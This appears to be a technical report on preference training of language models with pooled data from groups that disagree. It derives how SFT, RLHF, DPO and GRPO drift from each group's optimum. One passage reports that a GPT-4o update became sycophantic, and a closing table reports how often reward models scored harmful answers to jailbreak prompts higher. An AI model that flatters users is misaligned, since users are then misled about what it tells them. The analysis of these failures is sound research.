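# Training one model on pooled data from groups with different preferences: how far it drifts from each group's optimum, and what that costs

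## The setting: one model, several groups and a worked example

Preference training is the stage of building an AI assistant in which a developer adjusts a language model so that its answers suit the people who will use it. The training data consists of answers that people wrote as examples and choices that people made between two answers. Developers usually pool these judgements from many people into one dataset and train one model on it. If the people agree, pooling provides more data about the same target, but if they disagree, the model ends up at a compromise that can be far from what any of them wanted. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out that the standard methods treat annotators as interchangeable and conflicting preferences as noise around a common truth.

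### How a model learns from demonstrations and comparisons

A language model takes a text x, called the prompt, and assigns each possible response y a probability π(y|x). It then draws one response at random using these probabilities. The probabilities are the model's policy, and training changes them.

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu et al., 2024) describes the usual procedure in three steps. The first is supervised fine-tuning. People write good responses y to prompts x, and training raises the probability that the model π gives to these responses by minimising the average of −log π(y|x) over all the demonstrations. The resulting model is the reference policy, π_ref.

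Comparisons come next. The fine-tuned model produces two responses to the same prompt and an annotator picks the better one. To get from picks to something a computer can optimise, the developer assumes that each response carries a number, its reward r(y), and that people's choices depend on the difference between two rewards. The Bradley–Terry model makes this precise:

P(y₂ preferred to y₁) = σ(r(y₂) − r(y₁)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) is the logistic function.

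If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. A response whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73% chance, and one whose reward is higher by 4 has a 98% chance. A separate network, the reward model, then learns rewards that predict the annotators' choices by minimising −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). If it scores one response 3 points above another, the loss is about 0.05 when the annotator chose the higher-scored response and about 3.05 when they chose the other. The loss depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so adding 10 to every reward changes nothing, and a reward of zero has no special meaning.

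In the last step, the model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more likely, with a penalty for moving away from π_ref. Researchers call the whole procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

### Two distances between policies

We need a measure of how far one policy is from another, both to define the penalty and to support any claim that a model has ended up far from what a group wants. This report mainly uses two such measures.

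Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. It runs from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap).

- Take two policies over two responses, (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8).
- Their total variation is ½(0.6 + 0.6) = 0.6.

*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) uses the same numbers to show that a good match to the population as a whole is no evidence of a good match to anyone in it. Two equally large groups choose option A with probability 0.8 and 0.2, and a model meant to imitate them swaps the two, choosing A with probability 0.2 for the first group and 0.8 for the second. The model is off by 0.6 for each group, but the aggregate distance is zero because the people and the model both average 50/50. A model that could not tell the groups apart and answered 50/50 to everyone would be off by 0.3 for each group, and its aggregate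 distance would also be zero.

KL divergence (Kullback–Leibler divergence, in full) averages the logarithm of the ratio between two policies: KL(π‖π′) = Σ π(y)·log(π(y)/π′(y)), with natural logarithms.

- From (0.8, 0.2) to (0.5, 0.5) it is 0.8·log 1.6 + 0.2·log 0.4 ≈ 0.19.
- In the opposite order it is 0.5·log 0.625 + 0.5·log 2.5 ≈ 0.22.

So the order of π and π′ matters for KL divergence, unlike for total variation. It also has no upper limit, and is infinite whenever π gives some probability to a response that π′ never produces.

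### What one group would get from a model of its own

Call a set of people who share one reward function a group. (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, say "user type", and other papers say "sub-population".) Group u has reward function r_u and supplies a share w_u of the training data. If the developer trained a model for that group alone, the quantity to maximise would be

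F_u(π) = E_π[r_u] − β·KL(π‖π_ref).

E_π[r_u] is the average reward that the group gets from the policy's responses. The number β, the KL strength, sets how much the policy pays for departing from the reference. (Readers who go on to the survey by Halpern and colleagues should know that they use the same letter for the inverse, so that a large β there means a weak penalty.)

This problem has an exact solution, and it takes only a few lines to see why. Write π_u(y) = π_ref(y)·exp(r_u(y)/β)/Z, where Z is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substitute this into the objective and collect the logarithms, and the objective becomes

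F_u(π) = β·log Z − β·KL(π‖π_u).

The first term does not depend on π. The KL divergence in the second is never negative, and it is zero only when π equals π_u. Hence π_u is the unique best policy, the group optimum. To get π_u, we multiply each response's probability under the reference policy by exp(reward/β) and rescale. A response with zero probability under the reference policy stays at zero, however much the group would like it.

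The same formula, read backwards, gives a way to train without a reward model. Taking logarithms and subtracting one response from another makes Z cancel:

r_u(y₂) − r_u(y₁) = β·log(π_u(y₂)/π_ref(y₂)) − β·log(π_u(y₁)/π_ref(y₁)).

A policy therefore determines the reward differences for which it is optimal. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) substitutes the right-hand side into the Bradley–Terry formula and trains the policy to predict the annotators' choices as well as possible, without a separate reward network or reinforcement learning. If one reward function underlies the data and there are enough comparisons, DPO and RLHF have the same optimal policy. Shirali and colleagues show that when several reward functions underlie the data, DPO favours responses by their Borda count (the probability that a randomly drawn person prefers the response to a randomly drawn alternative) rather than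 by their average reward.

### Three groups and three summaries

Shirali and colleagues illustrate the problem with a summarisation example small enough to work through by hand. The prompt asks for a summary of an article, and the three possible responses are a short, a medium and a long summary. Group A strongly wants long summaries, group B strongly wants short ones, and group C mildly prefers medium. Each group supplies a third of the data, and the reference policy gives each length probability 1/3. The rewards come from their example, while the choice of β = 1 and the arithmetic below are added here.

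For group A the rewards are 0, 1 and 4. Their exponentials are 1, 2.72 and 54.60, which add to 58.32. Dividing each by the total gives about 0.02, 0.05 and 0.94. The uniform reference multiplies all three exponentials by the same 1/3, so it cancels. The other rows of the table follow the same way.

| Group | Share | Rewards (short, medium, long) | Group optimum (short, medium, long) | Average reward | KL penalty | F_u |
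|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/3 | 0, 1, 4 | 0.02, 0.05, 0.94 | 3.79 | 0.82 | 2.97 |
| B | 1/3 | 4, 1, 0 | 0.94, 0.05, 0.02 | 3.79 | 0.82 | 2.97 |
| C | 1/3 | 0, 1, 0 | 0.21, 0.58, 0.21 | 0.58 | 0.12 | 0.45 |

Some entries are off by 0.01 because of rounding. The last three columns show, for each group at its own optimum, the reward, the penalty for departing from the reference policy, and the difference between them.

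Under the Bradley–Terry model, these rewards also determine how people choose. A member of group A picks long over short 98% of the time and long over medium 95% of the time. A member of group C picks medium over either alternative only 73% of the time, and is equally likely to pick short or long when choosing between them. Even the optimal model for group C alone would return a medium summary only 58% of the time, because a one-point lead in reward does not justify moving further from the reference.

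The KL strength β matters as much as the rewards do. At β = 4, group A's optimum would be about (0.20, 0.26, 0.54), still close to the reference. At β = 0.5, group A's optimal policy would return the long summary 99.7% of the time. The weaker the penalty, the further the groups' optima can move from the reference and from each other.

At β = 1, the total variation distance between A's optimum and B's is 0.92, close to the maximum of 1. Group C's optimum is 0.72 from each of them.

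### How far today's assistants fit this description

Commercial assistants are trained with a more complex version of this recipe. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes fine-tuning a pretrained model on ideal responses "written by humans or existing models", then running reinforcement learning against several reward signals, including correctness, safety, agreement with a written specification and whether users like the answers. It doesn't give the signals' weights. An April 2025 update to GPT‑4o added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days because the model had become noticeably more sycophantic. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes a larger role for AI judgement. Claude itself uses a written constitution to produce training data, including rankings of possible responses, and one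 constitution covers all the mainline, general-access models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 also mentions crowd workers who help to improve its models through "preference selection". Both companies' products can fairly be described as one model trained on pooled judgements, if those include judgements a model makes by applying a text.

A written specification makes the labels more consistent without making the groups agree. As Halpern and colleagues note, a constitution is itself made by aggregating people's views, and someone must still use discretion when its principles conflict. If a specification favoured brevity and a model ranked summaries by it, the drafters would have decided against group A's preference before anyone compared two summaries.

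### When pooling produces drift

Suppose a developer pools the data from all the groups and has an unlimited amount of it. The pooled minimiser is the policy or reward that minimises the training loss averaged over this data, and a group's drift is the distance from the pooled minimiser to that group's optimum. Collecting more of the same data cannot remove drift, because the definition already assumes unlimited data. Drift arises only when two conditions both hold.

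**The groups want different things for the same prompt**, though how much they differ varies a great deal between prompts. When OpenAI asked over 1,000 people around the world about default model behaviour in 2025, their preferences agreed with its specification in many cases and clashed with it in others, but the company still concluded that no single set of behaviours will probably ever suit everyone. Groups can also have different preferences that don't conflict. Chakraborty and colleagues built a dataset from film reviews in which the majority cared about positive sentiment and very little about length, while a minority cared about brevity and very little about sentiment. A short, glowing text would have pleased both groups, but the model they trained on a single reward wrote very positive text and ignored brevity.

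**The model cannot tell from its input which group it is serving, or lacks the capacity to act on it.** The optimisation problem above separates by prompt: the best policy for one prompt does not depend on the best policy for another. If people in group A always wrote "a long summary, please" and people in group B always asked for a short one, a flexible enough model could learn the right answer to each prompt from one pooled dataset. It cannot give each group its own answer when both type the same words, which is common in practice. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that an assistant "rarely knows the user's full situation", and its default behaviour is a best guess for users who have not stated a preference. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, which put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week, conceded that "a single default can't capture every preference"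 and pointed to custom instructions, where users can write down their preferences. These instructions address this condition by putting information about the group into the input, but only for the users who write them.

The condition also requires capacity, which is less obvious. The exact solution assumes that the policy can take any value at each prompt independently, but a real network uses the same parameters for all prompts. A small model may be told clearly what the user wants and still blend the groups' preferences, because it cannot represent three separate ways of summarising. Sometimes a developer has both the information and the capacity but chooses not to use them. Shirali and colleagues mention cases where a shared standard of truth or safety should outweigh individual taste. The developer has then chosen to accept the drift, but still has to work out its effect.

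In the summary example, both conditions hold as long as all three groups type the same request. Some of the damage is then unavoidable under any training method. Total variation obeys the triangle inequality, so a policy's distances from A's and B's optima must add up to at least 0.92. Any single policy is therefore at least 0.46 away from the optimum of at least one of those two groups.

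## What a model trained on pooled demonstrations converges to

Supervised fine-tuning, the first stage of preference training, is the case of pooling that is easiest to solve exactly. Suppose that the members of group u write each response with the probability that it has under their group optimum π_u. (If they write something else, the results below still hold, with π_u standing for whatever they do write.) Group u supplies a share w_u of the demonstrations, so with unlimited data the training loss for a policy π is

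−Σ_u w_u Σ_y π_u(y)·log π(y) = Σ_u w_u·H(π_u) + Σ_u w_u·KL(π_u‖π).

The entropy H(π_u) = −Σ_y π_u(y)·log π_u(y) measures how varied group u's responses are. It does not depend on the model, so training minimises the second sum, the average KL divergence from the group optima to the model.

Let m = Σ_u w_u·π_u be the arithmetic mixture of the group optima. The pooled cross-entropy of a model π depends on the groups only through m, and it equals H(m) + KL(m‖π). This is smallest when π = m, so training on the pooled data is minimised by the mixture. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) obtain the same result in *Transcendence* for experts who each label an equal share of the data.

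A model that has learned the mixture behaves as if it picked a group at random for each request, with probabilities equal to the data shares, and then answered as that group would. In the summary example, it returns a short, medium or long summary with probabilities 0.39, 0.22 and 0.39. Every group ranks the medium summary first or second, yet the pooled model returns it less often than the reference policy did.

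The training loss in this example cannot fall below 1.07. Variety within each group's responses accounts for 0.51 of that, and disagreement between the groups accounts for 0.56. The loss curve shows only the total, so a high final loss could mean that the groups disagree or that each group writes varied responses.

Language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, which might seem to blur the groups together within a single response. It doesn't, if the model has learned the mixture. Given the text s so far, the probability of the next token t is

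Σ_u w_u·π_u(s)·π_u(t|s) / Σ_u w_u·π_u(s).

The model weights each group's continuation by how likely that group was to have written the text so far. Once a summary is longer than any group B would write, group B's demonstrations no longer affect how the model continues it.

### How far the mixture is from each group

The distance from the mixture to a group optimum has an exact formula. Let m₋u be the mixture of all the other groups, with their shares rescaled to add up to 1. Then m = w_u·π_u + (1 − w_u)·m₋u, and subtracting π_u from both sides gives m − π_u = (1 − w_u)·(m₋u − π_u). Taking half the sum of absolute values,

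TV(m, π_u) = (1 − w_u)·TV(π_u, m₋u).

A group's drift is the share of the data from other people multiplied by how much those people, taken as a whole, differ from the group.

For group A, the other two groups average to (0.57, 0.31, 0.11), which is 0.82 from A's optimum. A's drift is two thirds of that distance, or 0.55. Group B's drift is the same by symmetry. Group C's drift is smaller, at 0.35, because C's optimum overlaps more with the others.

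If K equally large groups have no responses in common, each is at distance 1 − 1/K from the mixture, which is 0.5 for two groups, 0.67 for three and 0.9 for ten. When the groups differ in size, the mixture is farther from the smaller ones. With a 90% majority and a 10% minority that share no responses, the distance is 0.1 for the majority and 0.9 for the minority. These distances assume unlimited data, and a finite sample adds estimation error.

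The formula describes a model that samples from its learned probabilities as they stand. Developers often lower the sampling temperature τ below 1 instead, which means raising each probability to the power 1/τ and rescaling, so that likely responses become likelier still. Zhang and colleagues show that this works as a majority vote among the people who supplied the data. They trained chess models on games by players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300. At a temperature of 0.001, both models played at a rating of about 1500, better than anyone in their training data. (A third model, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not surpass its data, which the paper connects with a lack of diversity in it.)

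The vote helps in chess because the players all want to win and make different mistakes. Among groups with different tastes, it removes the responses with less support. As the temperature approaches zero in the summary example, the policy approaches (0.5, 0, 0.5), so the medium summary disappears and group C's drift rises from 0.35 to 0.58. If group A supplied 36% of the data and the other two 32% each, everyone would get a long summary every time, and group B's drift would be 0.98. Judging a pooled model therefore requires knowing the temperature it runs at as well as the data it was trained on.

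### When the model is too limited to learn the mixture

A model with too little capacity cannot give the mixture's probability to every response, so it has to settle on something it can represent. Let θ be its parameters and θ_u the parameters that are best for group u. The simplest case to analyse is a quadratic loss,

L_u(θ) = ½(θ − θ_u)ᵀH_u(θ − θ_u),

where the matrix H_u is the curvature, meaning how steeply group u's loss rises as the parameters leave θ_u. Setting the gradient of the pooled loss, Σ_u w_u·H_u(θ − θ_u), to zero gives

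θ̄ = (Σ_u w_u·H_u)⁻¹·Σ_u w_u·H_u·θ_u.

A model trained on pooled demonstrations converges to an average of the groups' best parameters, weighted by each group's share of the data times the curvature of its loss. Suppose two groups supply equal amounts of data for a single parameter. The first group's best value is 0, the second's is 10, and the second group's loss is four times as curved. The model then converges to 8. In least-squares regression, the curvature is the average of the squared inputs, so a group whose inputs are typically twice as large gets four times the weight for the same amount of data.

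With two parameters, the pooled minimiser can lie off the line between the groups' best points. Suppose those points are (0, 0) and (10, 10), and the first group's curvature is 4 in the first coordinate and 1 in the second, while the second group's is 1 and 4. The pooled minimiser is then (2, 8), because each coordinate falls closer to the best value for the group that is more sensitive to it. This point is 8.2 from each group's best point, while the midpoint (5, 5) is only 7.1 from each. A pooled model can therefore be further from every group's best point than a plain average of separately trained models.

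For losses that are not quadratic, two bounds can take the place of the exact answer. Let L̄ be the pooled loss, and suppose its curvature in every direction is at least μ > 0 (strong convexity) and at most L (smoothness). The gradient of L̄ is zero at the minimiser θ̄. Smoothness means that between two points the gradient changes by at most L times the distance, so ‖∇L̄(θ_u)‖ ≤ L·‖θ̄ − θ_u‖. Strong convexity means that it changes by at least μ times the distance, so ‖∇L̄(θ_u)‖ ≥ μ·‖θ̄ − θ_u‖. Together,

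‖∇L̄(θ_u)‖/L ≤ ‖θ̄ − θ_u‖ ≤ ‖∇L̄(θ_u)‖/μ.

To use this, a developer trains a model for group u alone and measures the pooled gradient at its parameters, θ_u, without training the pooled model. Group u's own gradient is zero there, so the pooled gradient comes entirely from the other groups. In the two-parameter example, the pooled curvature is 2.5 in every direction, the gradient at (0, 0) has length 20.6, and both bounds give the exact distance. The bounds are usually looser. If the curvature ranges from 0.1 to 100, a gradient of length 1 shows only that the drift is between 0.01 and 10.

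Neural networks do not meet these conditions. Swapping two hidden units, along with their connections, changes a network's parameters but not its behaviour, so the loss has many separate minima, whereas a strongly convex function has exactly one. Networks also have directions in which the parameters can move with almost no effect on the loss, which pushes μ towards zero and the upper bound towards infinity. The distance between two networks' parameters is also a poor measure of how differently they behave.

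Even the example with three summaries fails the condition needed for the upper bound. We can describe the policy by its logits, the raw scores that a model exponentiates and rescales into probabilities, shifted so that they average zero. The curvature of the loss never exceeds ½, so the lower bound holds and places the pooled minimiser at least 1.4 from A's optimum. The true distance is 2.9. But the curvature approaches zero as the policy approaches certainty, so no single positive μ bounds it from below everywhere, and we cannot compute an upper bound.

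### Steering between two groups

*Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (Ke, Choudhury and colleagues, 2019) describes a model that learns to steer by copying a driver who passes an obstacle sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right. The model's policy can only be a bell curve of fixed width over steering directions. Trained by maximum likelihood, the model centres the curve between the two paths and drives into the obstacle.

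Suppose the two paths are at −1 and +1, the obstacle runs from −0.5 to 0.5, and both the drivers and the learner have a standard deviation of 0.25. Maximum likelihood here minimises the average squared distance to the demonstrations, so it centres the learner at zero, as the curvature-weighted mean predicts for two groups with equal curvature. The drivers hit the obstacle 2% of the time, and the learner hits it 95% of the time.

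The outcome depends on which divergence the training minimises. Maximum likelihood minimises KL(demonstrations‖policy), which is infinite if the policy never takes an action that the demonstrators sometimes take. It penalises actions that no demonstrator takes only a little, so a limited policy spreads out to cover all the modes (the separate peaks in the data). The reverse divergence, KL(policy‖demonstrations), heavily penalises actions that the demonstrators avoid but adds no penalty for leaving out one of their habits, so a limited policy concentrates on one mode. Ke and colleagues also consider the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages the KL divergences from the two distributions to their midpoint.

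| Centre of the learner's policy | KL(demonstrations‖policy) | KL(policy‖demonstrations) | Jensen–Shannon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight ahead | 7.3 | 5.4 | 0.61 |
| One of the two paths | 15.3 | 0.7 | 0.22 |

Ke and colleagues count Jensen–Shannon among the divergences that cover all modes, and in their experiments, methods based on it produced actions between the modes. But for the narrow curves used here, the exact divergence is lower when the policy fits one mode than when it falls between them, so landing between modes isn't a general property of Jensen–Shannon. If the policy is flexible enough to match the data, the choice of divergence makes no difference, because all three are zero when the policy equals the mixture.

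Ke and colleagues recommend the reverse divergence because they assume that any one of the demonstrated paths will do. That assumption suits a driver who doesn't care which side to take. If half the passengers need to go left and half need to go right, picking a side avoids the crash but takes half of them the wrong way. The harm from steering between the groups also depends on what lies between them. A medium-length summary lies between a short one and a long one, and groups A and B like it a little, while group C prefers it.

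*Imitating the Imperfect* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured how mixed demonstrations affect performance in simulated robots, though its demonstrators differed in skill, not preferences. The data for its six demonstrators came from two policies, one fully trained and one stopped early, mixed in varying proportions that averaged half and half. On the task of controlling a four-legged walker, the demonstrations scored 4,016 on average. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which trains the learner until a classifier cannot tell its behavior from the demonstrators', scored 5,660 when trained on only the good demonstrations and 1,387 when trained on all of them. Direct copying by maximum likelihood scored 1,342 on the full data.

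A learner that picked one of the two policies at random at the start of each run and followed it for the whole run would score about the average of the two. The actual learners did much worse. A walker that chooses each movement from its current position can mix the two policies' gaits from step to step and reach positions that neither policy visited. Pan and colleagues did not test direct copying on the good demonstrations alone, so only the GAIL comparison separates the effect of mixing from the general difficulty of the task.

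### Weights that do not come from the data shares

Curvature already makes a group's influence differ from its share of the data, and ordinary implementation choices can do the same. For example, a developer might divide the loss of each demonstration by its length so that long texts do not dominate. The pooled minimiser is then proportional to m(y)/length(y). If the medium summary is twice as long as the short one and the long summary is four times as long, the policy changes from (0.39, 0.22, 0.39) to (0.65, 0.19, 0.16). Group A's drift rises from 0.55 to 0.77 and group B's falls to 0.29, although the data are the same. Summing the loss over all tokens without this division leaves the mixture unchanged.

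In reinforcement learning, loss normalization also affects which response lengths the model favours. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) finds that dividing the loss by response length produces larger updates for short correct responses, which favours brevity among them. *Ring-Zero* (2026) reports that a per-token loss gave longer responses more credit when training a trillion-parameter reasoning model. If groups prefer different lengths, the choice of loss would favour some groups over others.

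Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used reinforcement learning method, adds a weight that depends on how easily a group is satisfied. For each prompt the model writes several responses and each receives a reward. GRPO subtracts the average reward of this batch, divides by the batch's standard deviation, and makes responses with positive results more likely and the rest less likely. (The "group" in the method's name is the batch of responses, not a set of people.)

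In *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment*, Wang, Peters and colleagues (2026) analyse the case where each response either passes or fails by the standards of the group being served. The typical size of the update is proportional to √(ρ(1 − ρ)), where ρ is the group's pass rate. The square root is 0.50 at a pass rate of 50% and 0.22 at 95%, so a group that the model nearly always satisfies, or nearly always fails, contributes less to each update than one with a pass rate near 50%. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the normalisation.

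An exact result in Bay and Yearick (2026), *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, supports the opposite conclusion. They prove that a GRPO update equals the batch's standard deviation σ times the contrast between its passing and failing responses. Without the division by σ, the update would be σ² times the same contrast. The imbalance exists either way, and dividing by σ reduces it.

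| | 50% pass rate | 95% pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Update size, with division by σ | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| Update size, without division | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Weight per unit of pass rate, with division | 2.0 | 4.6 |
| Weight per unit of pass rate, without division | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The lower half of the table matters more for drift. With large batches, GRPO maximises the average of 2·arcsin√ρ instead of the average pass rate ρ, and the slope of that function is 1/√(ρ(1 − ρ)). These slopes determine where the model settles when one group's gain is another's loss, while the size of the updates affects how fast it learns.

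Suppose two groups are equally large, and a model writes long summaries half the time and short ones the other half. The first group passes every long summary and no short ones, for a pass rate of 50%. The second passes one short summary in five and no long ones, for a pass rate of 10%. Without normalisation, the first group pulls the model five times as hard as the second. Normalising reduces the ratio to three to one, which in this case helps the group that the model was serving badly.

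Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, argue that such rescaling makes no difference at the optimum if the model is flexible enough to get every prompt right, since every increasing function of the pass rate is highest at 100%. A small test in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) fits this argument. A one-billion-parameter model trained briefly on school mathematics, where problems have right answers, reached 53 to 54% accuracy without the length and deviation scaling and 53% with it. But when groups want different responses to the same prompt, one model cannot reach 100% for all of them, so the rescaling can change the final policy. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) reports such a change in another setting, where training settles on a mix of answers because the rewards depend on the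 other responses in the batch. Normalising moved the policy that training converges to by up to 0.19, and trained nine-billion-parameter models came within 0.01 of the prediction.

Small batches reduce the weight of extreme groups further. When all the responses in a batch pass, or all fail, there is nothing to compare and GRPO makes no update. At a 95% pass rate, this happens in 66% of batches of eight. Based on Bay and Yearick's figures for that batch size, the average update shrinks from 0.22 to about 0.12 at a 95% pass rate, but only from 0.50 to about 0.47 at 50%.

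The correction that Wang and colleagues propose, P-GRPO, keeps a running mean μ_u and standard deviation σ_u of all the rewards seen so far for each group of people, and uses these in place of the batch's own figures. A response with reward R gets the value (R − μ_u)/σ_u. In terms of the batch's mean μ_b and standard deviation σ_b, this equals

(σ_b/σ_u)·(GRPO's value) + (μ_b − μ_u)/σ_u.

If the batch has the same mean and deviation as the group's history, the first factor is 1, the second term is zero, and P-GRPO is identical to GRPO. Wang and colleagues' pass-or-fail example makes this assumption, so their correction doesn't remove the factor √(ρ(1 − ρ)) there, contrary to their claim that it evens out the groups' contributions. It does repair the loss from small batches. A batch in which every response passes now produces an update, because the responses are compared with the group's history,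 and the average weight at a 95% pass rate returns to 0.22. Wang and colleagues report higher rewards than with GRPO in their tests. To use the method, a developer must know which group each prompt came from or infer it by clustering users, and neither is possible with anonymous data.

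## What a model trained on pooled comparisons converges to

Comparisons pool in a different way from demonstrations. Under the Bradley–Terry model, an annotator from group u picks y₂ over y₁ with probability σ(Δr_u), where Δr_u = r_u(y₂) − r_u(y₁). The fraction of all labels that favour y₂ is therefore

P(y₂ ≻ y₁) = Σ_u w_u·σ(Δr_u),

with ≻ meaning "preferred to". The reward model must reproduce this average of several logistic functions with a single one, σ(r̂(y₂) − r̂(y₁)), where r̂ is the learned reward.

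When there are only two responses, the reward model can always match the pooled choice rate exactly. The fitted reward difference is then log(P/(1 − P)), where P is the fraction of pooled comparisons that favor y₂. This is generally not the average of the groups' reward differences. Suppose half of the annotators have a reward difference of 5 in favor of y₂ and the other half have a difference of 1. They choose y₂ 99.3% and 73.1% of the time, which averages to 86.2%, so the fitted difference is 1.83. The average difference is 3, so the fitted difference is almost 40% too small even though all the annotators prefer y₂. This has the same effect on the final policy as a stronger KL penalty.

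### Why one reward cannot fit a mixed population

With three or more responses, there may be no reward that fits the pooled comparisons exactly. Under a Bradley–Terry model, reward differences add, so odds multiply. If people choose a over b at 3 to 1 and b over c at 2 to 1, they must choose a over c at 6 to 1. Pooled data can break this rule even when each group follows it. Suppose half of the annotators choose a over b 90% of the time and b over c 90% of the time, and therefore a over c 98.8% of the time, while the other half are indifferent between all three. The pooled rates are 70%, 70% and 74.4%, but a reward that matched the first two would predict 84.5% for the third.

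Shirali and colleagues prove that pooling populations that each follow a Bradley–Terry model can produce data that no single Bradley–Terry model fits. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) shows that one reward can fit the data if and only if the log-odds sum to zero around every closed loop of responses (a over b, b over c, c over a). In the example above, the loop sums to 0.63, so no single reward fits.

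*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) describes a more extreme failure. Three people rank three colours so that red beats blue, blue beats green and green beats red, each by two votes to one. By symmetry, the best single reward gives all three colours the same score. It therefore predicts a 50% chance that the majority's choice is preferred in each pair, when the true figure is 67%.

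Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that when no reward fits the data exactly, training finds the one whose predicted choices are closest to the real ones. Closeness is measured by KL divergence, averaged over pairs according to how often each pair was compared. If the three pairs in the 70–70–74.4 example come up equally often, the fitted model predicts 66%, 66% and 79%, which is wrong for every pair.

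Pooled preferences can pass the loop test even when people don't share a reward. In the summary example, the pooled annotators prefer medium to short 50.3% of the time, medium to long 50.3% of the time, and short to long exactly 50% of the time. These figures pass because the preferences of groups A and B are mirror images. A Bradley–Terry model fits the pooled data perfectly, even though these two groups, which make up two thirds of the population, want opposite things.

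### The Borda theorem

The fitted rewards usually have no simple formula, but they rank responses by Borda count, which is how often a response beats a random alternative. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves this for comparisons that depend on "hidden context", meaning anything that affects a person's judgement but that the reward model does not receive as input, such as the annotator's group.

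The proof needs one derivative, and Halpern and colleagues give a short version of it that covers any sampling distribution. Let D(y) be the probability of drawing response y for a comparison, with both members of each pair drawn independently. The derivative of the pooled loss with respect to r̂(y) is proportional to

D(y)·Σ_z D(z)·[σ(r̂(y) − r̂(z)) − P(y ≻ z)].

At the minimum this is zero for every response, so

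Σ_z D(z)·σ(r̂(y) − r̂(z)) = Σ_z D(z)·P(y ≻ z).

The right-hand side is the Borda count of y, with a response drawn against itself counted as half a win. The left-hand side is the win rate that the model predicts for y. So the fitted model gets each response's overall win rate right, even though it may be wrong about every individual pair. The left-hand side equals f(r̂(y)), where f(t) = Σ_z D(z)·σ(t − r̂(z)). Since f is the same for every response and strictly increasing, one response has a higher reward than another exactly when it has a higher Borda count.

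Halpern and colleagues trace the equation back to Zermelo and to independent rediscoveries by Bradley and Terry and by Ford, all of whom assumed that a single Bradley–Terry model had produced the choices. The proof doesn't need this assumption, so it also applies to choices pooled from different groups. It does assume unlimited data, a reward model that can score each response independently of the rest, and the same mix of alternatives for every response. If a developer compares some responses mostly with weak alternatives, the predicted and actual win rates still match, but f is no longer the same function for each response, and a response can have a high win rate without a high reward. If a response always wins, its fitted reward grows without limit. Siththaranjan and colleagues add a small penalty on large rewards, which restores a finite solution and preserves the ranking result when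 pairs are sampled evenly.

They also tested the theorem on an artificial problem whose options are numbers a from 0 to 1. Options below 0.8 are always worth a. Options from 0.8 upwards are worth 2a half the time and nothing the other half, so every option has an average value of a. The average value therefore rises steadily from 0 to 1, but the Borda count climbs to 0.9 and then drops to 0.45 at a = 0.8. The model's learned rewards followed the Borda count closely.

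Replacing r̂(y) with β·log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) in the equation above gives Shirali and colleagues' result for DPO, that the ratio π(y)/π_ref(y) ranks responses by Borda count. Because the ranking is by this ratio and not by π(y), the response with the highest Borda count can remain rare if the reference policy seldom produced it. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) shows more directly that DPO and RLHF give the same policy, even when the groups disagree, as long as both use the same β.

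### Strong preferences count for little

Suppose 80% of people prefer response a by 1 and 20% prefer response b by 10. The majority chooses response a 73.1% of the time and the minority almost never does, so response a wins 58.5% of the pooled comparisons. The fitted difference is therefore 0.34 in favour of a, even though the average difference across people is 1.2 in favour of b.

Making the minority's preference stronger would change nothing, because a person who already picks b every time cannot pick it more often. This puts a limit on what any minority can do. If its share is w and it always chooses b, then b comes out ahead only if (1 − w)·σ(Δ) < ½, where Δ is the strength of the majority's preference for a. That works out to

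Δ < −log(1 − 2w).

The threshold is 0.51 for a minority of 20% and 0.22 for a minority of 10%. Shirali and colleagues give an example above the 10% threshold. In it, 90% of the population score one response 0.5 above the alternative, and the other 10% find that response offensive and score it 10.5 below. Pooled training favours the offensive response, although the alternative has the higher average reward.

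Siththaranjan and colleagues give a more concrete example. A company trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers, who mostly come from high-income families. It asks them, among other things, whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most would prefer other content. The trained chatbot therefore mentions the grant less often, which slightly improves the answers for most users but deprives the others of information they rely on to pay for college.

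They explain the effect with an identity that holds when people always choose the response they value more: a response's Borda count is its average percentile across people's individual rankings. Someone who finds a response slightly worse than the rest and someone who finds it intolerable both rank it last, so they contribute the same number to the average.

Some evidence comes from real labels. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on a public Anthropic dataset in which annotators judged half the comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. They then tested the models on jailbreak prompts, which try to trick an assistant into giving a harmful answer.

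| Training labels | Jailbreak prompts where the model scored the harmful answer higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, pooled | 25.1% | 68.2% |

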